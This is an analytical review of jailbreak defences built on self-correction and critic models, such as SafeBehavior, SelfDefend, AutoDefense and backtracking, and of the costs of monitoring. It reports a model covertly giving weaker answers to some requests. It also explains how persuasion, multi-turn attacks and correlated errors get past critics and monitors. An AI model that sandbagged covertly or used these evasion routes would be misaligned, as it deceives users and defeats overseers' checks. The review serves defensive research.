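*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) checks for unsafe answers but does not rewrite them. The system prompts another instance of a language model to judge whether the finished reply is harmful, and flags the reply if it is.

They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and had each model judge both sets. The results differed greatly depending on whether the question came before or after the reply, as the table shows.

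| Critic | Author of the replies | Harmful replies caught (before / after) | Harmless replies flagged (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even harmless text, such as instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Putting the question last reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them.

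Phute and colleagues' sample is too small to support their conclusion that the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0". Even GPT-3.5's perfect record on 50 harmless replies is compatible with a false positive rate of about 6%. For Llama 2, they also picked out explicitly harmful replies by hand, so the critic was not tested on the vague and partial answers that are hardest to judge. The later *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) also criticises this work for not thoroughly testing attacked inputs. Its own tests support the general idea, since self-evaluation stayed accurate on text with adversarial suffixes (strings like those GCG produces) where harm classifiers such as Llama Guard failed. It acknowledges that self-evaluation can be attacked too.

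Some of the GPT-3.5 replies came from requests set in fiction or presented as serving a good purpose, and the second kind is close to persuasion. The critic saw only the replies, not the requests. But the experiment does not compare persuasive requests with other kinds, and both models are now outdated.

### Why a model might be able to use its own criticism

A chatbot that catches its own unsafe draft may still fail to write a better one. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model could improve an answer by reading earlier, scored drafts, without any change to its weights.

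They replace language with a much simpler problem. The model sees a query x, two possible answers y₁ and y₂, and scores that rank y₁ higher. It does not see the correct answer, which is a fixed linear function of x. Its own current guess is ŷ = Wx, where W is a table of numbers. They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into probabilities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(−‖ŷ − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖ŷ − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖ŷ − y₂‖²)]

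Here ‖ŷ − y‖² is the squared distance between the guess and an answer. To make the observed ranking more probable, one can adjust W by gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that most improves the fit. If x has length 1, the new guess after one step simplifies to:

ŷ′ = ŷ + 2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂)

The number η sets the step size, and β₂ is the probability that the formula currently gives to the worse answer. The guess moves in the direction from the worse answer to the better one. If the guess is 0, the better answer is 1, the worse answer is −1 and η is 0.1, the step moves the guess to 0.2. If the critic had ranked the answers the wrong way round, the step would have moved the guess to −0.2.

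According to the theorem, one layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these chatbots, can carry out this step exactly. The layer needs two attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier items it draws on. For a ranking of N answers, a stack of N − 1 slightly larger layers is enough.

This existence proof shows that suitable internal numbers exist, but not that training a chatbot on human text would produce them, nor that rewriting a drug recipe resembles fitting a linear function. Its most useful lesson is that the model will follow a bad critic as readily as a good one, because the critic's scores are its only evidence of what is right. When the researchers trained a small transformer on this task and replaced some of the scores with random numbers, its errors grew accordingly.

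They also tried a real loop on Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat. The model answers, says whether its answer was harmful and then answers again. On 100 harmful requests, they used GCG and AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces readable prompts. Llama 2 ended at 0% on both attacks with the two versions that checked its own answer to the current request, though a simple reminder also reached 0%. Vicuna is more informative:

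| Defence on Vicuna | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 91% |
| Self-reminder | 94% | 88% |
| Loop that repeats the user's request before the second answer | 2% | 88% |
| Loop that only asks the model to refine its first answer | 1% | 29% |

The researchers report that the model's judgement of its own answers was close to 100% accurate for jailbreaks. If that held for AutoDAN, nearly all of the failures came from rewriting. With d = 1 and p = 0.91 in the risk formula, a final attack success rate of 88% implies that only about 3% of rewrites were safe, compared with about 68% in the better version. The difference is that the first version gives the attacker's message back to the model just before it writes the new answer, and AutoDAN's messages contain instructions to disregard what came before. A system that refused whenever the critic flagged an answer as unsafe would have avoided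 the problem.

Wang, Wu and colleagues describe AutoDAN as persuasive, but it relies more on overriding instructions than on social influence. They tested no attack from the persuasion taxonomy. Still, if the system repeated a persuasive message before the rewrite, that message would presumably also get a second chance to work.

More rounds helped very little. Against GCG on Vicuna, one round of the repeating version left 4% of attacks successful and three rounds left 2%, while the time needed rose from about four times normal to about eight. In a separate test on social bias, models improved for up to three rounds when given a perfect critic, but got worse after about one when they relied on their own criticism. A model with 1.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) could not correct itself even when the critic was right. Larger current models may do better on all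 of this, but the tests are too old to show it.

### SafeBehavior

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, build a loop that rewrites only the drafts it is unsure about. It has three stages:

1. Before drafting, the model summarises what the user wants and why. If the intent is clearly harmful, the system refuses.
2. Otherwise, the model writes a draft and then analyses it, listing its purpose, risks and possible policy violations. It compares this analysis with its summary of the user's intent and gives a risk score from 0 to 1.
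3. The system releases drafts that score below 0.3 and refuses those above 0.7. It sends the ones in between back to the model, with instructions to remove anything risky and keep whatever is clearly safe.

The published instructions allow only five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With these thresholds, the system rewrites a draft only if it scores exactly 0.5. The study reports that attack success hardly depends on the lower threshold (the upper one is always 1 minus the lower). This result is only partly reassuring, because every lower threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 sorts the five scores in the same way.

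The researchers tested five attacks on two small open models and compared SafeBehavior with several older defences. The table gives the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. Papillon automatically varies readable prompts, IFSJ plants made-up examples of compliance, DeepInception uses nested fictional scenes, and PPPI disguises the request as a policy file.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Self-examination | SafeBehavior |
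|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Papillon | 34% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| IFSJ | 50% | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 74% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PPPI | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |

On Mistral-7B, SafeBehavior again stopped every attack except Papillon, which succeeded 8% of the time. On both models, it flagged none of the 150 borderline but acceptable requests that Zhao and colleagues had generated, though with a sample this small its actual false positive rate could still be about 2%.

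None of these attacks came from the persuasion taxonomy. The closest test used Siege, a multi-turn attack in which another model reads each reply and builds on any partial compliance, much as the foot-in-the-door technique builds on a small initial agreement. By the third round, Siege had succeeded in 96% of cases against self-examination, 72% against self-reminders and 14% against SafeBehavior. The study gives no figure for an undefended model. Self-examination stopped most of the single-message attacks on Qwen in the table, but almost none of the multi-turn ones. One likely reason is that each partial answer looks acceptable to a critic that reads it alone, a weakness that per-message monitors share.

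It is less clear that rewriting explains SafeBehavior's success. Zhao and colleagues also tested the stages separately and in pairs, averaging the results over the five single-message attacks. On average, 6% of attacks succeeded with intent inference alone, 3% with draft inspection alone and 10% with rewriting alone. Combining intent inference and draft inspection, without rewriting, reduced the average to about zero. Rewriting therefore could not improve safety any further in this test, as the simple risk model would predict.

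Rewriting would be valuable only if it kept borderline answers useful, and the study does not measure that. Scores on a short general-knowledge exam stayed the same, but exam questions rarely produce a borderline draft. A more informative test would use honest professionals' questions for which the chatbot's draft answers scored 0.5, and check whether the rewritten answers still helped them. SafeBehavior also releases its rewrites without checking them again, so it lacks the second check that almost halved the risk in the calculation above.

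### Changing course in mid-answer

A separate critic usually has to wait for a complete draft. The alternative, called backtracking, is to train the chatbot to detect a mistake while it is still writing and stop. Without this training, a model that has begun to comply with an unsafe request tends to continue, because safety training tends to concentrate on the first few words of a reply.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to produce a reset marker and start again when it detects that its partial answer is unsafe. The system removes everything up to the marker before showing the answer to the user, but the model can still read the removed text while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake. The model can reset only once per answer, but the paper finds that second attempts are almost always safe.

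Starting again is wasteful if only one paragraph of a long answer is bad. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, instead train the model to name the type of violation and state how many tokens to delete. A separate program deletes them, and the model continues from there. The program holds back only a small amount of text, so users can still watch the answer appear. This buffer must be at least as long as any passage the model might delete, or users will see text that is later deleted.

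Training has two stages. The researchers first insert harmful passages into good answers and teach the model to issue the deletion command and resume the original text. They then let the model write its own answers, and another language model scores the results:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1.0 |
| Wrote something unsafe and left it in | −1.0 |
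| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Deleted an unsafe passage and continued well | +1.0 |
| Deleted an unsafe passage but continued badly | −0.2 |

Suppose the model's corrections work 90% of the time and a passage is unsafe with probability q. With these numbers, the average reward is 0.88q − 0.5(1 − q) for deleting the passage and 1 − 2q for leaving it, so deleting is better once q exceeds about 44%. A model trained towards this reward should therefore leave a passage alone if it judges the passage to be probably safe. A user's claim to be a licensed chemist could lead the model to that judgement without making the passage any less dangerous.

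The main attack in the published tests inserts harmful text in the middle of the model's answer to see whether the model continues it. On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 81% of the time against the standard model, 61% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3% after the full backtracking training. On Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 75% to 3%.

The first stage of training seems to provide most of the protection. Averaged over five models, the attack succeeded 4.6% of the time after the first stage alone, the same rate as after both stages. The researchers' better training examples also preserved the quality of ordinary answers. A model trained with an earlier method won 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model, while the new examples raised this to 49.4%.

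An ordinary chatbot user can't insert text into the model's reply, so this attack is more a test of recovery than a realistic threat. It shows that a model can learn to abandon an answer that has started to go wrong, but not that it would do so after persuasion. Inserted text interrupts an answer the model was writing safely, whereas a persuaded model writes the harmful text itself, and the arguments that persuaded it are still in the conversation. Sel and colleagues also consider GCG and changes to the settings that control how the model picks words, but neither involves persuasion.

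### Reasoning about safety before answering

A model can also assess the risk before it writes anything. This lowers p, the chance of an unsafe draft in the formula, and leaves the critic fewer unsafe drafts to catch.

General reasoning ability is not enough for a chatbot to catch its own unsafe answers. Under the six attacks used by Wang, Yang and colleagues, reasoning lowered the share of safe answers from 75.6% to 52.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 84.3% to 42.1% for Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B. Even when the researchers asked harmful questions directly, reasoning lowered Pangu's share from 99.8% to 75.0%. They suggest that each step of reasoning is another chance for the model to produce a justification for complying, though they did not examine the reasoning to check. Adding a role prompt raised Qwen's share of safe answers with reasoning to 90.8%. These are small models, and the larger systems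 that providers deploy may behave differently.

Models do much better when developers train them on what to reason about. The clearest example is TRACE, which checks the conversation for manipulation before each reply. The foot-in-the-door attack succeeded against it for only one goal in five. Among results on self-correction, broadly defined, this is the most relevant to persuasion.

One way to combine the two approaches is to put a loop behind a model trained to reason. With p = 0.20 and d = r = 0.9, the simplest loop would reduce the remaining risk to about 0.04. That estimate is probably too optimistic if the same model acts as critic, because it has already thought about the unsafe drafts and decided to write them, so it is likely to approve many of them again.

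## Can the checker be persuaded too?

The critic in a self-correction loop is usually a language model too, and often the same one that wrote the draft. An argument that persuaded the chatbot may therefore also persuade the critic.

### When the critic and the chatbot fail together

In the risk formula p(1 − dr), d is the share of unsafe drafts that the critic catches. A developer would normally estimate d from a mixed collection of harmful replies. Suppose five in six of those replies came from crude attacks and the critic catches 98% of them, while one in six came from persuasion and the critic catches half. The critic then catches 90% overall, but d is only 0.5 for a user who relies on persuasion. With p = 0.513 and r = 0.9 as before, the remaining risk for that user is about 0.28, not the 0.10 the developer would have expected.

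A second critic helps only if it catches drafts the first one misses. If two critics each catch half of the persuaded drafts and their errors are unrelated, they catch 75% between them and the risk falls to about 0.17. If they miss the same drafts, the risk stays at 0.28.

Models with unrelated errors are hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement is higher for models that share a developer or a base architecture, and for models that are individually more accurate. A stronger critic may therefore be more accurate but less independent of the chatbot it checks.

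*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) finds correlated errors even between two kinds of automated judge. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, and a decision model from a second vendor showed much the same pattern. The paper can't separate possible causes such as shared training, overly literal reading and unclear marking conventions. Neither study tested jailbreaks, but both make it risky to assume that a critic from another company will make different errors.

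### Four places to put the critic

| Critic | What it reads | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Everything, while still acting as the user's assistant | Distance from the user's argument and from its own earlier concessions |
| Same model, fresh context | Material that the provider passes on for inspection | Any protection from having different training |
| Separate model, full conversation | Everything, as an outsider | Protection from the persuasive text itself |
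| Separate model, reply only | The draft answer | The user's purpose and the earlier turns |

A critic is least protected when it works in the same conversation as the attacker. In the Vicuna experiment described earlier, repeating the attacker's message before the rewrite made the self-correction loop almost useless against AutoDAN. A fresh context removes the accumulated conversation and gives the model the task of inspecting the request instead of fulfilling it.

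Hiding the user's messages gives more protection, but it removes the user's true statements along with the false ones. A list of overdose thresholds reads the same whether the chatbot wrote it for a nurse or for someone in crisis. A critic that sees only the list must apply one rule to both or guess. It also can't detect when a harmless-looking reply is the last piece of something the user has been assembling for ten turns. Giving it all the chatbot's earlier replies, without the user's messages, might solve the second problem, but none of the studies below tried that.

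Hiding the messages from the checker does not always hide the argument either, because a chatbot that has accepted a false claim may repeat it in its answer. In one of the Talos logs, the model also supplied a justification of its own.

### SelfDefend: a second copy that inspects the message

*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) runs two copies of a model at once. One answers the user's message normally, while the other receives the same message with instructions to look for harm. The system releases the answer only if this checker writes "No". Because the checker never sees the answer, this is a parallel check rather than a full self-correction loop.

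The researchers wrote two versions of the checker's instructions. In the direct version, the checker must quote any part of the message that might break the rules. In the intent version, it must summarise what the user really wants, then judge that summary.

With GPT-4 as both answering model and checker, and with the direct instructions, the average success rate across ten kinds of attack fell from about 32% to 5%. The share of ordinary requests answered fell from 97.3% to 94.6%. With the same instructions, GPT-3.5 as a checker missed 96% of AutoDAN attacks, more than the 90% it had complied with as an answering model. The intent instructions cut its misses to 35%, so a fresh context is not enough without instructions on what to look for.

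None of the attacks came from the persuasion taxonomy. The closest were PAIR and TAP, which rewrite a request in fluent prose. The published rates for these two are enough to calculate how often the checker caught attacks that the answering model would have refused anyway, and how often it caught those that got past that model. The table combines 100 PAIR and 100 TAP attacks on each answering model. The "tuned Llama-2" is a small separate checker that the researchers trained on GPT-4's judgements, using the direct instructions.

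| Answering model | Checker | Caught, if the model refused anyway | Caught, if the attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, direct | 98% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, intent | 96% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | Tuned Llama-2 | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-2 | Tuned Llama-2 | 95% | 67% |
| Mistral | Tuned Llama-2 | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | Tuned Llama-2 | 82% | 83% |

With the intent instructions, GPT-4 caught about 80% of all these attacks but only 45% of those that had got past its other copy. So a d of around 0.5 is realistic for drafts produced by successful attacks, at least for a model of that generation.

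The separate checker did no better than GPT-4 with the direct instructions. Its errors appeared unrelated to the answering model's only when that model was GPT-3.5. It did worst on attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4, which was used to train it, and next worst on those that had succeeded against Llama-2, its base model. This is the pattern to expect if models inherit weaknesses from their base models and from the models used to train them.

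There are other explanations, though. Each answering model faced different attacks, and one that gets past GPT-4 is probably subtler and harder for any checker to catch. The study also counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. PAIR and TAP sometimes make a request less harmful while rewriting it, so some of the "missed" attacks may have been harmless questions that both models were right to accept.

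Wang and colleagues also ran two tuned checkers together, one with each set of instructions, and blocked a message if either objected. Against 100 PAIR attacks on GPT-4, one checker missed 17 and the other missed 19. Both missed the same 12 attacks, compared with about three if their errors had been unrelated. Using different instructions therefore added some protection, but much less than you would expect from their separate scores.

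The idea behind SelfDefend has a further weakness against persuasion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a short paper, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, arguing that every jailbreak must eventually put a harmful request in the prompt, where a checker can find it. This is true of a plain request wrapped in a story, but not of one split into innocent pieces over several turns, or one whose harm depends on whether the user really is a pharmacist.

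### AutoDefense: reviewers that never see the request

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, keep the user's message away from the critic on purpose, because it might contain text that tricks a language model. Three copies of a model, each with its own instructions, review the reply:

1. An intention analyser works out what the reply is for.
2. A prompt analyser guesses what plain request could have produced it.
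3. A judge uses both analyses to decide whether the user may see the reply.

Guessing the request from the reply recovers some context without the attacker's wording. The researchers hoped that a plain version of the request would trigger the reviewers' own safety training. But the guess can recover only the subject, because the reply rarely reveals who the user is or why they asked.

The test on GPT-3.5 used 390 harmful questions and an attack that forbids the usual refusal phrases and dictates how the answer must begin. Three Llama-2-13b reviewers cut the attack success rate from 55.7% to 8.0%. They also blocked 6.8% of harmless replies, which is a lot for a public service.

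Most of the benefit came from having any reviewer, since a single one working through the same steps cut the attack success rate to 9.4%. The researchers say results improved with more agents in most cases. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine reviewing models between one agent and three, but attack success fell for only four and rose for five. With GPT-3.5 as the reviewer, attack success rose from 7.4% to 14.0%, while the share of harmless replies blocked fell from 4.4% to 1.0%.

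*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) repeated the test with three attacks, using GPT-3.5 both to write and to review the replies. GPT-4.1 labelled the 390 replies to each attack.

| Attack | Harmful replies let through (1 / 2 / 3 agents) | Harmless replies blocked (1 / 2 / 3 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 / 36 / 41 of 190 | 27 / 7 / 2 of 200 |
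| BetterDan | 5 / 29 / 31 of 116 | 200 / 26 / 3 of 274 |
| JB | 6 / 82 / 139 of 215 | 110 / 40 / 19 of 175 |

Adding agents made the system more lenient, which helped both honest users and attackers. Against JB, a single reviewer let through 3% of the harmful replies, while three reviewers let through 65%. These results contradict the abstract, which describes the multi-agent systems as more resistant to jailbreaks.

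Wit and Pang suspect that splitting up the task leaves no agent with a view of the whole. JB replies give a normal answer, often a refusal, and then a second answer in another persona. The opening refusal seems to have led the reviewers to treat the reply as safe, so the reply alone can mislead the critic.

Their examples suggest another possibility, that a chain of agents could produce its own excuse for a harmful reply and pass it along. When a reply described how criminals avoid surveillance, the analysis passed to the judge described it as informative and educational. However, a single agent had also accepted that reply, and some of the labels are debatable. One reply labelled harmful only listed programming languages that people use to write malware.

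AutoDefense also provides the only direct measurement here of how hiding the request from the checker affects its performance. With the classifier Llama Guard as the checker, 29.4% of attacks succeeded when it read only the reply and 21.3% when it also read the request, so seeing the request helped even though it contained the attack. This doesn't show whether seeing the request would also help against persuasion. Llama Guard's developers designed it to read both parts, so removing one puts it at a disadvantage, and the attack gave orders without arguing for them. If the request argued well, the checker could do worse reading both parts than reading only the reply.

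### Reviewing agents in a health-education chatbot

The studies so far used single messages. Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, tested a reviewing filter under pressure over several turns. Their chatbot, based on GPT-4, explains schizophrenia using a manual written for patients and carers. It must say when it goes beyond the manual and must not take on other roles, such as therapist.

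Three judges check each reply. One compares it with the passages it cites, one examines claims without a citation, and one checks its tone and role. The researchers found that judges with narrow tasks agreed better with people than one judge given all the tasks. A cheaper model screens each reply first, and GPT-4 reviews anything it flags. If GPT-4 rejects the reply, another agent edits it. The chatbot also receives the criticism as a warning for later turns.

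The researchers first talked to the unfiltered chatbot until it began to drift from its role. Other chatbots then took over as the user and tried to draw it further, each towards a different kind of expertise. The researchers ran three four-reply conversations per role with the filter on and three with it off. Three people rated every reply for compliance on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows how many replies received a median rating of at least 3.

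| Role the chatbot was drawn towards | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction expert | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Social activism expert | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Diet expert | 10 of 12 (83%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The difference is large, but 12 replies per condition is a very small sample. Each set of 12 came from only three conversations with the same starting point, which makes the effective sample even smaller. The same person wrote the system and designed the tests, and the researchers had adjusted the judges' instructions using scenarios similar to the ones in the experiment. They checked for false alarms with only ten ordinary questions. The filter objected to two of the answers, and most of the raters agreed with both objections.

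With the filter off, no conversation produced a passing reply after a failing one. Waaler and colleagues call rule violations "self-perpetuating". With the filter on, five of the nine conversations contained a reply rated 0, and three of those later returned to a rating of 4. The other two ended with the reply rated 0, so the chatbot had no chance to recover.

A chatbot reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so one lapse can serve as a precedent. This resembles the commitment cue in the Wharton experiments and is a good reason to keep the critic out of that conversation. A reviewer who catches one bad reply may also prevent several more. The researchers did not test the editing and the warnings separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

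The chatbot was under pressure to exceed its role, but nobody asked it for dangerous content. The judges could also check many of its claims against a written source. Most critics lack this advantage, and a general chatbot has no manual that lists every acceptable answer.

### Can a model improve an answer without outside help?

That advantage is central to a wider dispute about self-correction. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the model reviews its answer without outside information such as test results, reference texts or human comments.

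The main sceptical result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models a question, told them to review their answers and then asked the question again. Earlier work had reported large gains from this procedure. The researchers found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows how accuracy changed when they removed this help.

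| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2-70b, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Letting several copies of the model debate did not solve the problem. On the mathematics test, three copies that produced nine answers over two rounds of debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The researchers also found that some published gains from self-correction came from poor initial instructions. In one writing task, the model scored 81.8% with better initial instructions, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

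One explanation for failed self-correction is that models can't reliably tell whether their own reasoning is correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports the same weakness but finds that models can correct an error once someone shows them where it is. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) reports that its prompting method helps models find and fix wrong answers without outside feedback. Its test problems averaged 52 words and mostly had a number or a name as the answer, so they were easier to check than a long piece of advice would be.

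*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026) tested three models on difficult mathematics problems and found that they detected between 10% and 82% of their errors. Detection rates did not predict correction rates. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model noticed no error. All three models did worse when told where the error was, which contradicts the 2023 finding.

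The paper's main claim is that weaker models correct a larger share of their mistakes. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and DeepSeek 16.7%. But DeepSeek answered 94% of 500 problems correctly, so it made only about 30 errors and corrected about five. With so few errors, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026) argues that self-correction helps on some tasks and not others, and that models can check an answer against explicit constraints. This seems the best way to reconcile the results, and it is fairly good news for safety. Checking whether a text gives quantities and temperatures for making a controlled drug is closer to checking an explicit constraint than checking whether a proof is correct. A safety loop can also refuse when it can't produce a good rewrite, whereas leaving a maths problem unanswered counts as a failure.

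The good news applies only to content that is unacceptable no matter who asks for it. If whether a request is acceptable depends on the user's story being true, the critic has no explicit constraint to check and no outside evidence. It must judge the same claim the chatbot has already judged, from the same text. Using a different model or a fresh context may make the critic more sceptical, but neither provides evidence about whether the user is a nurse.

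### When the critic ruins a good answer

A critic can also do harm by objecting. Huang and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to mathematics problems, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On the common-sense test, the instruction to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards other plausible options. *Are You Sure?* (2023) likewise finds that models perform worse after a user challenges their answers. A model that changes its answer under pressure from a user may also change it when a critic objects, whether or not the critic is right.

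In a safety loop, the usual result would be a needless refusal or an answer with the useful part missing. One review lowered Llama-2's mathematics score from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the wording of the review prompt. Adding reviewers can also make the problem worse. When AutoDefense used Llama-2-7b, moving from one agent to three cut attack success from 10.9% to 3.1% but raised the share of harmless replies blocked from 17.2% to 37.3%.

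If attacks are rare, even a much better critic could send back more good drafts than unsafe ones, just as most of a monitor's alarms can be false. What happens to those good drafts then matters more to most users than the share of unsafe drafts the critic catches.

One precaution is to make the critic quote the passage it flags, as SelfDefend's direct instructions do, and to keep the original draft if the critic can't. Another is to have the rewriting step change only that passage. Waaler and colleagues' filter could fix a flagged reply by adding a sentence that told the user to check with a therapist, which leaves the rest of the answer intact if the flag was mistaken. That works when a reply only lacks a disclaimer, but adding one to a drug recipe doesn't remove the harmful content.

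## What do these defences cost in a live service, and what have providers deployed?

Suppose a chatbot service handles one million conversations a day and 0.1% of them are attacks. A monitor that detects 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1% will raise 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Better detection barely helps. Even if the monitor caught every attack, only about 9% of its alarms would be real, because nearly all of them come from the 999,000 harmless conversations. The false positive rate matters much more:

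| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.09% | about 900 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90% |

Few of the monitors described so far come close to 0.09%. Zscaler's classifier, the strongest of the separate conversation monitors, wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. At that rate, it would raise about 28,000 false alarms a day in this example, against 921 real ones.

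### False alarms in real conversations

Zscaler deliberately included difficult harmless conversations in its test, so its classifier might do better on ordinary traffic. Few studies have people check a monitor's alarms on real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did so for 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, but they looked for signs of suicide risk and self-harm rather than jailbreaks. The study is a preprint, and four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

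A language model judged each conversation four times. One flag was enough for a conversation to count in the first batch, but the second required three. Two psychologists then reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's live classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed out of four | 1 | 3 |
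| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Found to contain neither risk | 231 (84%) | 33 (49%) |

The percentages in the last row show that the judge wrongly flagged at least 2.3% of harmless conversations in September and at least 0.33% in December. They are not false positive rates for the live classifier, because the clinicians saw only conversations that it had missed. Requiring three flags probably explains much of the drop, though the batches came from different months. The stricter rule would also discard any real case that the judge flagged only once or twice.

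At 0.33%, about one alarm in five would be real in the million-conversation example. Jailbreaks are probably much rarer on a general chatbot than suicide risk is on a mental-health service, which makes monitoring for them harder.

The live classifier missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk, but the chatbot still gave crisis information in 77 of them. Providers can't rely on the chatbot to make up for a jailbreak monitor's misses in the same way, because the monitor matters most when the chatbot has already been persuaded to comply.

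### Delay, computing cost and streamed text

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. If a checker waits for a complete answer of 600 tokens and the model writes 60 tokens a second, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. If the system shows the text immediately, the user may read dangerous content before the checker has finished.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's compromise, an output classifier that estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops streaming the answer when this estimate passes a threshold, but it can't take back text the user has already seen.

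The service also has to stop streaming an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. In a test of this system, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, which made it seem that one participant had found a jailbreak that answered every target question. That many tokens is roughly 100 words, enough for several steps of a recipe.

The computation required varies widely between defences. JailGuard needs eight replies to every message, and Gradient Cuff can need 110. A self-correction loop has to check every draft at least once and rewrite any that fail, and both steps delay the reply to the user.

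A cascade is cheaper. An inexpensive check reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a share e of the traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is:

c₁ + e × c₂

The first check can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse requests itself. In Ash's live classifier, a fast model is meant to miss as little as possible, and a slower language model then filters out the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the first check for biological risks tests only whether the content relates to biology.

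### What to do after an alarm

Refusing takes the least computation, while rewriting requires generating a second draft. A provider can also switch to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), requests that trigger the safety classifiers of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An honest user still gets an answer, and an attacker who persuades the weaker model gains less.

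This works best when users know about the switch. *Grounded*, by aicentral, reports that at launch Fable 5 also deliberately gave weaker answers, without telling users, to requests it classed as frontier AI development. Developers were angry, and Anthropic apologised within two days. It then revised the model's system card (its published safety report) to say that these requests would switch to an Opus model instead. However, a visible notice also lets attackers learn which wording triggered the classifier.

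When Ash's classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's answers more closely for up to five turns. The conversation continues, so a false alarm does honest users little harm, and less than a refusal would. A chatbot could treat a borderline question about medicines in much the same way, but not a request for help making a nerve agent.

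Human review is expensive. At two minutes per alarm, the 10,890 daily alarms in the opening example would take 363 hours to read, which would require about 45 people working eight-hour shifts. Human review would also be too slow for someone waiting for an answer, so it is better suited to decisions about accounts.

### Monitoring the account

Several alarms from the same account are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose an honest user has 30 conversations a month and the monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance of at least one false alarm that month is 26%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.3%. If an attacker makes ten attempts and the monitor has a 50% chance of detecting each one, the attacker will set off three or more alarms about 95% of the time.

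This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but in practice certain subjects trigger them. A toxicologist might trigger three in a morning, while most users never trigger one. Counting alarms therefore protects the average user but concentrates the errors on professionals who have good reasons to ask about those subjects.

Account bans depend on recognising the attacker. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, says that OpenAI may disable a user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

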